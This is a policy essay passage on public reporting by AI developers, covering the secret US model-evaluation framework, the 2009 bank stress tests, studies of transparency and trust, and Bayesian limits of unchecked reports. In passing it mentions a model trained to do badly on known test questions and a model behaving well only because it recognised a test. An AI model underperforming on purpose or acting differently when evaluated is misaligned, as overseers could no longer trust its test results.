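The US federal government has gone further towards confidential oversight. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials use classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order told officials to set out this process in a voluntary framework within 60 days, and does not authorise them to require licences.

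Officials finished the AI model evaluation framework in August, but the White House does not plan to publish it, and the order does not require it to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies at a briefing on 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Attendees could not photograph the document and have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The same article also reports that the final version contained no process for reporting incidents publicly.

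Even the companies may not know which models the definition covers. Axios reported that it includes closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not make clear what "state-of-the-art" means.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government responded with 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also signed a letter asking for publication, according to Semafor.

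Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Security is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but not the procedure. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

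De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She points out that export rules have for decades set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Anyone, including the company itself, could work out whether the rules applied to a company.

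With the AI framework secret, people can infer almost nothing from a model's release. If a new model goes on sale and the government does not comment, officials may have tested it and found it safe, they may have decided it was not powerful enough for the framework to cover, or the developer may never have submitted it.

The public can sometimes see that the government has acted without knowing why. In June, it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, for nineteen days by De Mooy's count. Officials had published no criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether they had acted carefully or arbitrarily. De Mooy also cites reports that, days after the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, to stop publishing its assessments.

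A writer at Semafor suggests a less sinister explanation for the secrecy: the government has not yet worked out a proper method, so it has little to hide. If so, people who assumed that officials were protecting them would be wrong, and the secrecy would keep them from finding out.

The government has been more open about a later agreement. On 29 September developers signed a White House accord that would have outside auditors check their internal controls and a board committee review the results. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that after a meeting on 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire the auditors by the end of the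 month. None of the milestones CNA lists involves publishing the auditors' findings.

### The bank stress tests of 2009

American bank regulators had to make a similar choice during the financial crisis. In early 2009 investors did not know which banks could survive a deeper recession, and were reluctant to invest in any of them. Officials used confidential information on loans to estimate what each of the 19 largest banking groups would lose. The Federal Reserve published its method in April and the results for each bank in May. Ten banks had to raise a total of about $75 billion, and most of them raised the money from private investors. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, later called the stress tests a critical turning point in the crisis.

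Officials published enough for outsiders to see what they had tested for, how each bank had done and what it had to do next, but they did not publish the loan files.

| | Bank stress tests, 2009 | AI reviews under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The 19 largest banking groups | Developers that volunteer |
| How officials test | Method published before the results | Classified |
| Results | Published for each bank | No duty to publish |
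| After a bad result | Raise a stated sum within six months | Secret, if the framework covers it |

The comparison has limits because the tests were for investors, who understood banks' accounts, had their own estimates to compare with the official ones, and could respond by buying shares. Depositors and taxpayers benefited mostly because investors did. People exposed to AI risks seldom have such expertise or money, so they would depend more on researchers and journalists to interpret the results.

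The US Treasury had also promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it elsewhere. Without that promise, publishing the names of weak banks might have caused a panic. An AI regulator that announced a dangerous weakness before anyone had fixed it could do similar damage.

Publishing results does not make regulators competent either. In 2010, European supervisors published the results of tests that Ireland's two largest banks had passed, and within months Ireland needed an international rescue because of its banks. Since the results were public, anyone could see that the tests had been too lenient. If officials had passed the banks in private, outsiders would have had much less reason to doubt the next verdict.

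### What has to be public

A regulator can stand in for the public when it can obtain the facts, has the staff to understand them and can stop a company that takes unacceptable risks. People also need to be able to check that it uses these powers well. At a minimum, that means publishing:

- which models officials review, which dangers they test for and what can follow from a bad result
- the outcome of each review, how long it took and the main reason for the decision
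- each serious incident, including which developer was responsible, when it told officials and what was done about it
- every penalty, restriction and exemption
- yearly totals, so that people can notice a regulator that never refuses anything

De Mooy proposes a similar but shorter list, with yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction. She would let officials classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The reasons and the incident reports are worth adding because the public cannot tell a careful regulator from an arbitrary one by totals alone. Officials could delay an incident report until the developer had fixed the weakness, provided they later published the date they first heard of it.

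If a regulator did all this, premise 3 would be false for the people it protects. The regulator's decisions would give them evidence about developers, and its record would show them how far to trust the regulator itself. Developers could then publish less themselves, although much of what the regulator published would still describe what developers had done.

No regulator described here meets that standard, so the premise holds for now. The EU's regulator has the necessary powers but publishes little, California's receives few reports, and the rules of the federal review are secret.

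Even an exemplary regulator would not represent everyone affected by AI. The phone owners under surveillance in Mali cannot vote for the governments that oversee OpenAI or Anthropic, and officials in Washington or Brussels have no duty to put these people's safety first. A public report is one of the few kinds of evidence they could see without an official's permission.

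## Whether disclosure raises public trust

Many people who want developers to publish more expect this to increase public trust in them. Researchers have tested this mainly on governments and health authorities, and at least once on fictional AI companies. On average, openness seems to raise trust a little, but in some experiments it made no difference or lowered trust. In one large study, frank bad news made people trust the source more but want the product less.

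### An experiment with invented AI companies

The experiment closest to the question comes from Singapore. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) recruited 600 people through Telegram groups in February 2024 and asked them to grade fictional companies. Each description had five statements, which covered how much the company explained about its technology, whether it considered society and listened to customers, whose standards it followed, what data it trained on, and how many kinds of situation its technology could handle.

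Each of the five statements came in three versions, so there were 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them. The researchers treated the first 13 grades as practice and analysed the other 27, a total of 16,200 across all participants.

The paper does not give the range of possible grades, so the effects are easier to compare with each other than to judge on their own. A company with the lowest version of every statement scored about 2.87, and the table shows how much the better versions added to that score.

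| What participants read about the company | Compared with | Added to the grade |
|---|---|---|
| It gives full explanations of how its technology works | No explanations | 1.82 |
| It gives selective explanations | No explanations | 0.87 |
| It sees the benefits for society and uses customer feedback | Neither | 1.52 |
| It sees the benefits for society but ignores feedback | Neither | 0.69 |
| It follows international industry standards | Its own internal standards | 0.62 |
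| It follows national industry standards | Its own internal standards | 0.47 |
| Its technology handles a variety of complex situations | Standard situations only | 0.14 |

Full explanations counted about thirteen times as much as high reliability. In a second part of the experiment, participants chose which of two companies they trusted more. When each company had one outstanding quality and was average in everything else, participants chose the company with full explanations 72% of the time. They also preferred it to the company that listened to customers, but by a narrower margin, choosing it 57.5% of the time.

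This is weaker support for disclosure than it appears, because "transparency" in the experiment meant explaining the technology. None of the descriptions mentioned a safety test, an incident or a mistake.

Participants also never read an explanation, only one sentence saying that the company provided explanations. *AI You Can Trust* (2025), a summary from the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, where two of the three researchers worked, concludes that the act of explaining builds trust and that understanding the explanation does not matter much. The experiment cannot show this, because participants had no explanation to understand. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected other people to examine the technology and share their opinions of it. If so, participants were relying on intermediaries and gave the company credit before any of them had examined the technology.

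The short descriptions probably also exaggerated the effect, because someone who knows only five things about a company will give each of them a lot of weight. Someone deciding in real life whether to trust OpenAI has already used ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuits and formed an opinion of the chief executive, so one more fact may have little effect.

### What openness has done for governments

Governments have published information about themselves for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have studied the effects in dozens of countries. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2022) combined 436 results from 49 studies and found that transparency had a positive effect on trust, averaging 0.13.

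Studies measure trust on different scales, so researchers who combine them must convert the results to a common unit, called an effect size. An effect of 0.13 is small in either of the units they usually choose. If it is a difference in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), it would move a person from the middle of the trust ranking past about 5 in 100 people. If it is a correlation, differences in transparency would account for less than 2% of the variation in trust.

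The effect was weaker when people got the information through a computer and when it concerned how officials made decisions. It also did not increase linearly with the level of transparency. Developers publish nearly everything online, and the most important part of a risk report is often the reasoning behind a decision to release a model. If the same pattern holds for companies, their reports would probably raise trust less than the average effect suggests.

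An average also depends on the quality of the studies behind it. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies and found that 19 of them measured both transparency and trust from the same source, typically by asking the same people how open the government was and how much they trusted it. This is a serious weakness, because a cheerful person may rate both highly and a cynic may rate both poorly even if openness has no effect on trust. About 90% of these 19 studies found that transparency raised trust, and none found that it lowered trust. Of the other 27, ten found a positive effect, eight a mixed one, six a negative one and three none at all.

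Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2017), in *25 Years of Transparency Research*, reviewed 187 studies and concluded that government transparency was effective at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption, but less effective at producing trust. A developer's report could likewise make the company more careful without raising public trust in it.

One of those reviewers, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University, had already run three experiments for his study *Transparency and trust*. Openness did not raise trust in the experiments, but people who were disappointed by how open the government was could trust it less. He called transparency a "hygiene factor". A restaurant's clean kitchen is another example, since it attracts few diners, but many would leave if they saw a dirty one. On this account, a developer that publishes a good report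 should expect to avoid suspicion but not to win much admiration.

### Knowing that information exists

The Singapore participants rewarded companies merely for offering explanations. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, expected Americans to respond similarly to their own government. Few people ever request a government document, but knowing they could might reassure them. In two experiments, some participants read about the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request federal records, or about the government's open data. They trusted government agencies about as much as participants who had not read this, or slightly less. The researchers suggested that talk of transparency might remind people of corruption and waste.

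Ripamonti got the opposite result in an experiment with 103 American adults, who each read about eight police or sanitation departments in invented cities. They were told whether each department published "a lot of" or "very limited" information about its performance, finances and public meetings, but again did not read the information itself. Participants then estimated what percentage of the time citizens could trust the department to behave ethically. Estimates started at about 42% and rose by 13 percentage points when a department published a lot about its performance, 10 points for finances and 7 for meetings.

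It matters for AI which of these results is the better guide. They may differ because the experiment used invented departments, so participants had no earlier opinion to overcome. Ripamonti also suggests that because agencies did not choose to have a Freedom of Information Act, people learn nothing about an agency's motives from hearing about it. The experiment gives this second explanation some support. Departments that disclosed more than the law required scored about four points higher for ethical conduct than those that disclosed only the minimum. The gap was slightly larger for wanting what was best for the city, but they did not score significantly higher for efficiency.

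If Ripamonti is right, laws such as SB 53 could reduce how much reporting improves a developer's reputation. When a few companies published safety frameworks voluntarily, readers could take this as a sign of good intentions. Once every large developer must publish one, readers can credit a company only for what its framework contains or what it adds to the legal minimum. The public would still be better informed, but trust might not rise.

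### Regulators that explained their decisions

A Dutch experiment comes closer to a report of actions, because participants read about something an organisation had done. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, studied 1,546 people who broadly matched the adult population of the Netherlands. Each person read about the education inspectorate, the health inspectorate or the financial markets regulator. A control group read only a general description of the agency. The others read how the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and eventually punished it. Some also learned how the agency had decided to punish the organisation, or why, or both.

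Reading about the decisions raised trust in the education and health inspectorates. For the financial regulator, the results pointed in the same direction but were too weak to rule out chance. Adding the reasons made a clear extra difference only for the education inspectorate, whose decision participants considered the most difficult of the three.

The researchers suggest that people normally judge a distant agency by stereotypes about government, and that details of a real decision make the agency feel less distant. This may be harder to achieve in a technical field such as finance. Before the experiment, only 28% of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what the financial regulator did, compared with 59% for the education inspectorate and 54% for the health inspectorate.

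Advanced AI is at least as technical as finance. A report on how a developer blocked images of child abuse might affect readers as the school and hospital stories did, because they already understand the harm and can picture a good response. A report on whether a model crossed a threshold for biological weapons might not change their trust. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to doubt that every part of a developer's report would have the same effect.

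### Why the results point in different directions

The effect of disclosure on trust depends partly on what people learn from it. In a South Korean experiment that Ripamonti describes, bad results from a policy against identity theft lowered trust in the government, while good results left it unchanged. In Britain, people trusted a police force more after reading good news about its performance. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis of 461 results from 75 studies, found that performance information tended to have stronger effects when the news was good and when a third party delivered it. Developers who wanted only to raise trust would therefore publish good results and have a third party report them.

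Disclosure can raise trust even without good news. When participants in a Dutch experiment learned about the results of policies on air pollution, they judged the government more competent whether the results were good or bad. Americans who received a statement from Social Security, the state pension system, learned more about the system and gained confidence in it. The statement was useful to them because it described their own pension.

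People also compare what they read with what they expected. Ripamonti describes a Swedish experiment in which people trusted the health service less after learning how officials set priorities for treatment, and a Dutch one in which people who saw more of a local council's deliberations trusted it less. Participants may have expected a more orderly process. Someone who assumes that developers can stop a dangerous training run instantly would be similarly disappointed to learn that OpenAI took more than two and a half hours to do so in September. Her trust would fall, but it had been based on a mistaken assumption.

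People's existing opinions can affect how they react to the same information. In an Irish experiment during the pandemic, detailed information about the government's performance raised trust among people who already trusted the government and lowered it among those who did not. Researchers who look only at average trust can miss such opposite reactions. If half the public starts with high trust and gains 10 points after reading a report, while the other half starts with low trust and loses 10, the average stays the same but the gap between the two groups grows by 20 points.

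The Irish pattern would be bad for AI developers, since most Americans already don't trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology. However, an experiment with Dutch government websites found almost the reverse. A very open website about air pollution raised trust among people who knew little about the subject and generally distrusted the government. A less open one lowered trust among people who also knew little but generally trusted the government, perhaps because they had expected better. In Ripamonti's own experiment, publishing a lot about finances seemed to lower trust among people who thought transparency unimportant.

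Long reports may also overwhelm readers, who might then give up or suspect the company of hiding something in the text. The experiments described here provide little evidence on this because participants read only short texts or a single sentence, whereas Anthropic's risk report is 186 pages long.

Most people would hear about such a report from a journalist or a friend. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, describe pessimists who think that government is too complicated to explain easily to the public and that openness will mainly produce more scandals. The same could happen with a developer's report. An expert might read 40 pages on safeguards and be impressed, while everyone else sees a headline about the one that failed. An experiment that gives participants the report itself does not measure the effect of hearing about it secondhand.

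### Frank bad news

Readers may also treat disclosure as a sign of honesty, whatever it contains. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read messages that openly described its good features or its bad ones.

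Open descriptions of the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it, but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist who led the research, said in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people who receive vague information feel they may be misled. He called the hesitancy that frankness causes "reason-based". Officials can respond to a worry about a specific side effect by explaining how rare it is, but they have much more trouble answering a general suspicion that something is being hidden.

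The experiments are especially relevant to AI because the researchers measured opinions of the product and of the organisation separately. If a developer reports that one of its safeguards fails in 2% of attacks, some customers may decide not to use the model, and some citizens may oppose its release. The same people might become more willing to believe the developer the next time it says that a model is safe. A company that looked only at its sales would miss any increase in trust and conclude that disclosure had been a mistake.

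The comparison between health authorities and AI developers is imperfect because health authorities do not usually profit from the vaccines they recommend. Readers might find a developer's admission more convincing because it could cost the company money. They might also suspect the company of admitting a small fault to distract them from a large one.

Balanced information seems to raise trust most among people who are not already convinced. In an April 2021 trial with British adults, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers compared a message meant to persuade people to get vaccinated with one that set out the evidence on both sides. Readers overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A study of messages about nuclear power, which like advanced AI can have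 rare but catastrophic accidents, had similar results.

However, expressing doubt does not always build trust. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, published in April 2026, tested a revised statement by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the CDC says in the statement that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, and accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. Participants who read it trusted the CDC less, considered vaccines riskier and were more likely to engage in conspiratorial reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, framing based on uncertainty "raises doubt".

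The difference is probably whether the doubt is justified. Petersen and colleagues described real drawbacks of a vaccine, while the CDC's statement presented a link that large studies have failed to find as if it were an open question. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of communicating uncertainty on public trust also depends on whether the evidence agrees with what people already think. A developer that is unsure whether its tests captured a model's full abilities should therefore say exactly what it is unsure about and why, rather than warn generally that AI is unpredictable.

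### Labels on AI-written content

In a different group of experiments, participants learn that someone used AI to write a text or make an advertisement. News reports sometimes cite these experiments as proof that transparency about AI destroys trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 of them, summarised in *LLM or Human?* (2026), and found that disclosing the use of AI consistently reduced trust in the people and organisations that did so, because others saw their work as less legitimate.

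*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) showed 40 news readers articles with no disclosure label, a one-line label or a detailed one, and found that not every label reduced trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed label, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of seeing more. Developers could offer the same option in a safety report, with a short summary that expands to show the full evidence.

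Otherwise, these experiments test how a label disclosing AI use affects trust in a writer, not how a safety report affects trust in an AI developer. A reader who sees the label may trust the writer less because she thinks he made less effort. A safety report describes what a developer did about dangers in its model. The same reader could trust OpenAI completely and still think less of a columnist who let ChatGPT write his column.

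### The experiment nobody seems to have run

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment measuring how reading a developer's safety report affects people's trust. The nearest recent evidence is observational. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which studied how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. It argues that companies that do disclose risks gain little credit, and may even attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal.

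A good experiment would measure whether reports help people tell a careful developer from a careless one, as well as whether they raise trust. It would need invented companies, because nobody knows for certain how careful the real ones are. For example, two companies could each discover that its model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and each add a classifier to block such requests. The careful company delays the release to test the classifier and fix the weaknesses it finds, while the careless one releases on time without testing it.

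Researchers could randomly assign participants to seven groups. One group would read only a general description of a developer. The other six would form three pairs, with one group in each pair reading about the careful company and the other about the careless one. The first pair would read their company's reassuring report, which mentions the classifier but not whether anyone tested it. The second pair would read their company's candid report, and the third would read a news article about that candid report. The researchers would then compare average trust in the two companies within each pair.

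To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 930 people in each. But the important comparison here is between two differences, for example whether the difference between companies is larger with the candid reports than with the reassuring ones. Detecting an equally small effect there takes about 1,860 people per group, or about 13,000 in total. Petersen and colleagues recruited that many, so a study of this size is feasible.

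Participants should say how much they trust AI companies before reading anything, so that researchers can see whether the report divides them as the Irish information did. Afterwards, they should rate the company's honesty and competence separately, say whether they would accept the model's release, and answer a few factual questions to show whether they understood the report.

The researchers should also contact all participants again a month later and tell half of them that a criminal got past the classifier. Having warned people that the safeguard could fail might protect the company, or people might remember the warning and blame the company for releasing the model anyway. Experiments that end when participants finish reading cannot show which would happen, and Ripamonti found no studies that followed people over time.

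A second version could use a real company, about which participants already have opinions. One group might read OpenAI's full timeline of the September incident, including the long delay before staff stopped the run, while another might read only the claim that monitoring had caught the problem. This would show whether the vaccine results carry over to a company with something to sell, though not whether participants had judged OpenAI correctly.

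In the version with invented companies, the most worrying result would be if reassuring reports won as much trust as candid ones. Developers would then have little commercial reason to admit problems, and readers would depend on others to find out what a report left out.

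## How much a published report proves

The fourth premise of the argument for public reporting is that published reports can give people evidence about the companies that put them at risk. A report does this only if a careless developer is less likely than a careful one to publish it.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 of 200 developers manage risk soundly, meaning that they look hard for serious dangers and fix what they find before release. With no other information, a reader should put the chance that any one developer is sound at 50%. If 95 of the sound developers and 80 of the unsound ones publish a reassuring report, readers see 175 such reports. The chance that a developer that publishes one is sound is then 95/175, or about 54%, only four percentage points higher than before.

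This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(sound | report) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The result depends on how 95% compares with 80%. A longer or more polished report makes no difference unless unsound developers would find it harder to produce.

The 80% is an invented figure, but unsound developers do have good reasons to publish. A report costs little to write, customers expect one, and California now requires one from the largest companies. Many unsound developers would also be sincere. A company that tested its model badly may have found no problems and may honestly report that. Laws against misleading statements deter liars, but they do much less to stop a company from reporting wrong conclusions that it believes.

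Suppose next that outside checkers stop three-quarters of the reassuring reports that unsound developers would have published, and never stop a sound developer's report. Only 20 reassuring reports from unsound developers now reach the public, so the chance that a developer with a reassuring report is sound rises to 95/115, or 83%. The table also shows the results for weaker checks, under the same assumption about sound developers' reports.

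| Share of unsound developers' reports that checkers stop | Chance that a developer is sound if it publishes a reassuring report | Chance that it is sound if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 20% |
| A quarter | 61% | 11% |
| Half | 70% | 8% |
| Three-quarters | 83% | 6% |

A check that misses half of the bad reports is therefore still worth having, because it adds 16 points to the reader's confidence, four times as much as the unchecked report did.

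Publishing more unchecked reports is a poor substitute for having them checked. Five reassuring reports in a row would raise the figure to about 70% if they were independent. But the same company writes all five, probably using similar tests that miss the same problems, so the fifth adds very little to the first.

Some unverified statements are more credible than others. For example, OpenAI's admission about its September training run is more credible because the company had little reason to invent a fault of its own.

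### What silence proves

The last column of the table shows that readers should hold silence against a developer more when reports are checked. Without checks, 5 sound developers and 20 unsound ones publish no reassuring report, so a silent developer has a 20% chance of being sound. With the strongest checks, the number of silent unsound developers rises to 80, and the chance falls to 6%.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can be damaging. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can withhold that information, but cannot get away with lying because buyers can check any claim. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose four companies have safeguards that stop 95, 85, 75 and 65 of every 100 attacks. If none publishes its figure, readers will assume that each stops about 80, the average. The companies with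 95 and 85 therefore gain by publishing. Readers then know that the two silent companies average 70, so the company with 75 publishes as well. That leaves one silent company, which everyone can tell is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

How much a published report proves depends on whether readers can check its claims. If they can't, the company with 65 can claim 95, and so can the others. Readers then learn nothing from the figures or from a company's silence, because a bad company could publish a false number as easily as a good one could publish a true one. In the worked example, silence is informative even without checks, but only because the example assumes that unsound developers fail to publish four times as often as sound ones. If both published 95% of the time, a silent developer would still have a 50% chance of being sound.

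Readers also need to know that the company has the information. A report may lack a test result because the developer never ran the test, or because it has a legitimate security reason for withholding the result.

In practice, silence about AI risk is so common that it proves little. *Unmitigated?*, an October 2026 study of how large companies respond to AI risks, covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers searched 539 public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. For the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. The researchers concluded that outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its risks well without saying so from one that does not manage them at all. By Bayes' rule, if 40% of sound companies and 30% of unsound ones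 published, silence would lower a reader's estimate of the probability that a company is sound only from 50% to 46%.

The companies that acknowledged risks tended to choose familiar ones. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the largest 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, in which a model acts against the goals of its designers or users. Across the whole study, the researchers found no correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. Seventy-one of the largest 100 companies described measures against AI risks, but they rarely linked them to particular risks, so readers could not judge whether the measures were adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the sample because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew it in December 2025. The study is therefore better evidence of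 how companies in general report AI risks than of what the leading developers publish.

### What developers disclose

Two indices cover the developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public, from the sources of their training data to their whistleblower policies. Seven companies submitted reports for it, and the researchers gathered information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results.

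The average score was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because the index changed and half as many companies submitted reports. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, nine were unchanged, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

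IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index's list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which ask for this information, and it estimates that its model cost only about $10 million to build. A company with a far more expensive and capable model would have more secrets that competitors or attackers could use.

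The results on risk matter most for the argument about public reporting:

- 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do
- four tested for risks before release and published the results at release
- three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported how well their safeguards work
- one (IBM) published what outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, and none did so for tests of safeguards

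Wan and colleagues suggest that the gap between the first two figures exists because good results on ability help sell a model, while results on risk can lead to lawsuits. Their index measures only disclosure, so a company that reports an alarming result can score the same as one that reports a good one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge the quality of what companies do. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three did better on sharing information than on most other subjects. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its plans to control AI systems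 that match or exceed human abilities. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July.

The grades depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the expert graders have serious worries about advanced AI. It also reports Mistral's complaint that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. A strict panel might lower every developer's grade without changing the ranking much, but if Mistral is right, the ranking is also unfair.

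A more basic limitation is that the Future of Life Institute cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Its index and the transparency index both make missing disclosures easier to notice because they use the same questions for every company. But neither is designed to detect false answers, so a good grade from either still largely reflects what a company says it does.

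### Checking a promise against its next version

Readers can compare a published promise with the next version without inside information, as with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels. Outsiders could establish this because the companies had published their safety frameworks.

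In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the documents and reported that the promise had disappeared. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. The company's list of past versions did not highlight the change, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current framework set out which abilities would require the fourth level, but the framework still lacked the detailed early-warning tests that the original promise had included.

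Comparing versions of a company's framework shows that its rules have changed, but is much weaker evidence of whether the company has become less careful. The comparison is also possible only for companies that publish. DeepSeek and Mistral had no frameworks, so nobody could accuse them of weakening one. If critics treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will learn to promise less. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* identifies the same danger in New York's law, which, like California's, holds developers to frameworks they write themselves.

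### The objection that publicity spoils the evidence

Onora O'Neill made a more general form of this criticism in her 2002 Reith Lectures on BBC radio. She argued that people who know everything they write will become public may massage the truth, and that "evasive and uninformative statements may substitute for truth-telling". Her examples include head teachers who write bland references. If developers behave the same way, publishing reports makes the careful ones harder to recognise, because their lawyers will recommend the same safe phrases that careless companies use.

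The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *On "Transparency is Surveillance"* that honest experts can do even worse damage than O'Neill's experts, who keep their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen worries that honest experts will stop acting on any reason the public would not understand. People need experts because experts notice things that others miss, often through experience they cannot put into words. If experts act only on what they can explain to everyone, the public loses the benefit of their expertise.

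Nguyen's main example is Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities. For years its ratings relied heavily on the share of a charity's donations that reached the people it served. This seemed sensible to donors, including Nguyen, and charities competed to spend less on staff and equipment. Many people who worked in charities knew that beyond a certain point these savings made a charity worse at its job.

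A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose an experienced researcher suspects that a model behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test. She has read thousands of the model's answers and something about them seems wrong, but she cannot express that as a number. If her managers have to justify a delay in public, they may find it easier to rely on the test score and release the model. Their report would be accurate, but the need to justify a delay publicly would have contributed to a worse decision.

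A report need not reduce everything to a score. A company could write that it delayed a release because two of its five biologists thought a test understated the danger. Other biologists could evaluate that opinion, even if most readers could not. Readers need no expertise to understand a plain account of events, such as a statement that staff took two and a half hours to stop a training run.

The choice of measure also matters. *Unmitigated?* cites research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government required them to report emissions annually. A company that improves its emissions figure also reduces the harm emissions cause, whereas a charity's overheads are only loosely connected to the good it does. Developers could likewise report successful attacks by real users. The number of tests they ran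 would be a worse measure, because they could raise it by running easy tests.

Nguyen thinks transparency is worth using when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. He accepts that it helps to fight corruption and bias, which rely on unexplained judgements just as expertise does. The stakes in advanced AI are high. "Corruption" is probably too strong a word for most of what happens at developers, but the people who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that earns money by releasing it.

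None of these replies fully answers O'Neill, because a company can still describe events blandly and choose flattering measures. But outside experts could examine the company's real reasoning in private and then publish their conclusions. The staff would be explaining themselves to people who understand the subject, and the public would not have to rely only on the company's own account.

### Independent verification

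*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, presents the combination of trust and verification as the idea behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. So far the law provides for much more trust than verification. Unlike the Illinois law, it requires no audits, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and assessment.

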